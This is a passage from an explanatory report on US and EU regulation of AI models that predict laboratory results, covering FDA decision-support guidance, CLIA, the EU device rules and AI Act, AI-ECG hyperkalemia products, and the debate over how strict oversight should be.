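A series of results could also count as a "pattern" and fail the first criterion. In the FDA's examples, software that estimates the size of a heart attack from troponin results over 24 hours is a device, but software that interprets a hospital patient's daily chemistry panel and suggests several options for fluids can be exempt. The agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements. A model like LabTOP, which uses a long series of results from intensive care, could be classified either way.

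#### Single answers and urgent decisions

Software that gives one specific diagnosis or instruction fails the third criterion. In January the FDA said it would not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. At a March event, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said this policy can also cover a single risk score (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, transcript, 2026). A model that predicts low ferritin from a patient's other results might qualify.

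Many other models count as devices because they are used for urgent decisions. The FDA reasons that professionals with little time can't properly review a recommendation and are more likely to rely on it too much. An alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis is therefore a device even if it uses only the patient's record, and a hyperkalemia alarm in an emergency department would probably be treated the same way. The FDA's examples also include software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours. But Deoras said that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails the criterion, and that using software in acute care does not by itself make it a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time critical".

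The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the inputs, training data and validation results in plain language, including groups of patients in whom performance is untested or highly variable. The output should also identify missing or unexpected inputs. These recommendations would help doctors judge a predicted result, but they don't require any particular accuracy.

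#### Updating a cleared model

A company usually needs the FDA's permission before selling device software. One route is 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Retraining the model could then require another submission. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the company has described in advance. *Heartvue.ai, Innolitics Achieve FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Cardiac MRI Analysis Platform* (Hodson, 2026) describes software for heart scans that the FDA cleared with such a plan about five and a half months after submission. A similar plan could cover recalibration of a model that predicts potassium levels, so that a hospital that needs the update would not have to wait for another clearance.

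### Laboratory law and results that nobody measured

US laboratories work under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). eCFR's *Part 493—Laboratory Requirements* sets the conditions laboratories must meet to be certified to test human specimens. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a laboratory as a facility that examines "materials derived from the human body" for purposes such as diagnosis.

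A heart tracing is not obviously a material taken from the human body, which is what CLIA covers, so an AI-ECG program that predicts potassium seems to fall outside CLIA. If so, the 0.3 mmol/L limit on laboratories' potassium errors would not apply to it. Calculated LDL cholesterol is different because a certified laboratory measures its components and reports the result.

Laboratory regulations may not clearly cover predictions made from other blood results. The data came from a specimen, but the program analyzes numbers, perhaps on a company's computers far from the laboratory. A federal advisory workgroup discussed this problem in 2022. According to CDC's *CLIA Regulations Assmt WG Report*, the regulations use the word "materials" without defining it. The workgroup suggested defining it and treating the analysis of data sent outside the laboratory as part of the test system, which would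 make it easier to apply laboratory standards to some predicted results.

Dark Daily reports that in 2025 the federal government eliminated the committee that received such advice. The rules may still change, because the government has since asked for comments on the future of CLIA. CAP's *CLIA's future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026) describes the pathologists' September response, in which they address AI and ask for a balance between safety and the burden on laboratories.

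### European rules

The European Union has one regulation for medical devices and another for in vitro diagnostic devices, which examine specimens from the body. An AI-ECG model falls under the medical device regulation because it examines no specimen. Software that predicts one blood result mainly from others would generally fall under the in vitro diagnostic regulation. Both regulations cover software intended for diagnosis, and neither has an exemption as broad as the American one for decision support. Hospitals can make devices for their own patients under lighter rules if they meet certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs.

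The diagnostics regulation has applied to new products since May 26, 2022. Some products sold under the older rules can stay on the market until the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on their risk class, if their makers met earlier deadlines for moving to the new system.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds further duties for makers of high-risk AI. AI is high-risk if it is a medical or diagnostic device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside body's assessment. Most software that predicts results for treatment decisions would meet this test. Makers must manage the AI's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep logs and allow people to oversee it, with specific attention to automation bias. The act originally set these duties to begin for medical devices on August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2, 2028,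 at the latest. The 2027 date applies unless such an amendment takes effect first.

### Products on the market and a warning about glucose

In February 2024 the FDA warned patients and clinicians not to use smartwatches or smart rings that supposedly measure blood glucose without piercing the skin. The warning, *Do Not Use Smartwatches or Smart Rings to Measure Blood Glucose*, states that the agency had not authorized, cleared or approved any watch or ring to measure or estimate glucose on its own. It did not cover watch apps that display readings from an authorized glucose monitor with a sensor under the skin. The risk is greatest for people with diabetes, who could take insulin because of a falsely high reading and develop dangerously low blood sugar.

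Companies have been trying for years to bring to the US market products that use AI to detect high blood potassium (hyperkalemia) from an ECG. In September 2018 the FDA gave one of these, KardiaK, which uses a portable ECG, a "breakthrough device" designation (AliveCor, 2018). The designation speeds up FDA review of devices for serious conditions but does not allow a company to sell the product.

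AK+ Guard, which detects moderate to severe hyperkalemia from a single ECG lead, received the same designation in January 2025. Its maker, AccurKardia, later began a pilot study of more than 150 patients in hospitals, clinics and homes. BriefGlance's *AI ECG Wins Award for Detecting a Silent Killer Via Smartwatch* reports that the FDA had not cleared or approved AK+ Guard as of about May 2026. AccurKardia has announced clearance for another product, AccurECG 2.0, but that is a general program for interpreting ECGs.

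South Korea has approved ECG Buddy, an ECG program whose product page lists hyperkalemia screening among its functions. LinkOnBiz reports that more than 100 Korean medical institutions use the program and that it had gained European certification by February 2026, but does not specify whether the certification covers hyperkalemia screening.

The FDA has cleared AI-ECG software for other conditions. In August 2026 it cleared a program that looks for signs of high pressure in the lungs' arteries (Hodson, 2026, *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*). The clearance covers patients aged 40 or older who have certain symptoms, and doctors should not use the program alone for diagnosis or to monitor a patient over time. Similar limits on a potassium product would rule out monitoring dialysis patients between blood tests, which is one of its most attractive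 uses.

### Lighter or stricter regulation

The case for lighter regulation is that delay also harms patients. If an alert safely prevents unnecessary blood draws, a long review leads to more needle sticks, anemia and cost. Hospitals may also abandon useful models of their own if they have to meet the same requirements as a company selling a device nationwide. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The comments are about generative AI, but the argument applies to other models too.

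McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the FDA's January guidance as part of a more hands-off approach that lets companies sell more products without review.

Those who want stricter rules point out that a bad model can come into wide use before anyone tests it independently, as the first Epic sepsis model did. The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM, 2026) called in February for Congress and federal agencies to extend CLIA explicitly to AI. It also asked for agreed validation standards and warned that models trained on unrepresentative patients could worsen inequalities.

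According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA head Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate set of rules for models that academic hospitals build and use themselves. The models would then be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

The current US exemption depends mainly on a model's inputs and on how urgent the decision is. AI-ECG alarms therefore do not qualify, even though a blood test would soon expose their errors. A model that advises doctors to skip routine tests is more likely to be exempt, although its missed cases are much harder to notice. Full device review may be excessive for such a model, but requiring a hospital to audit a few hundred of the skipped tests and report the results would cost little and directly address the main risk.
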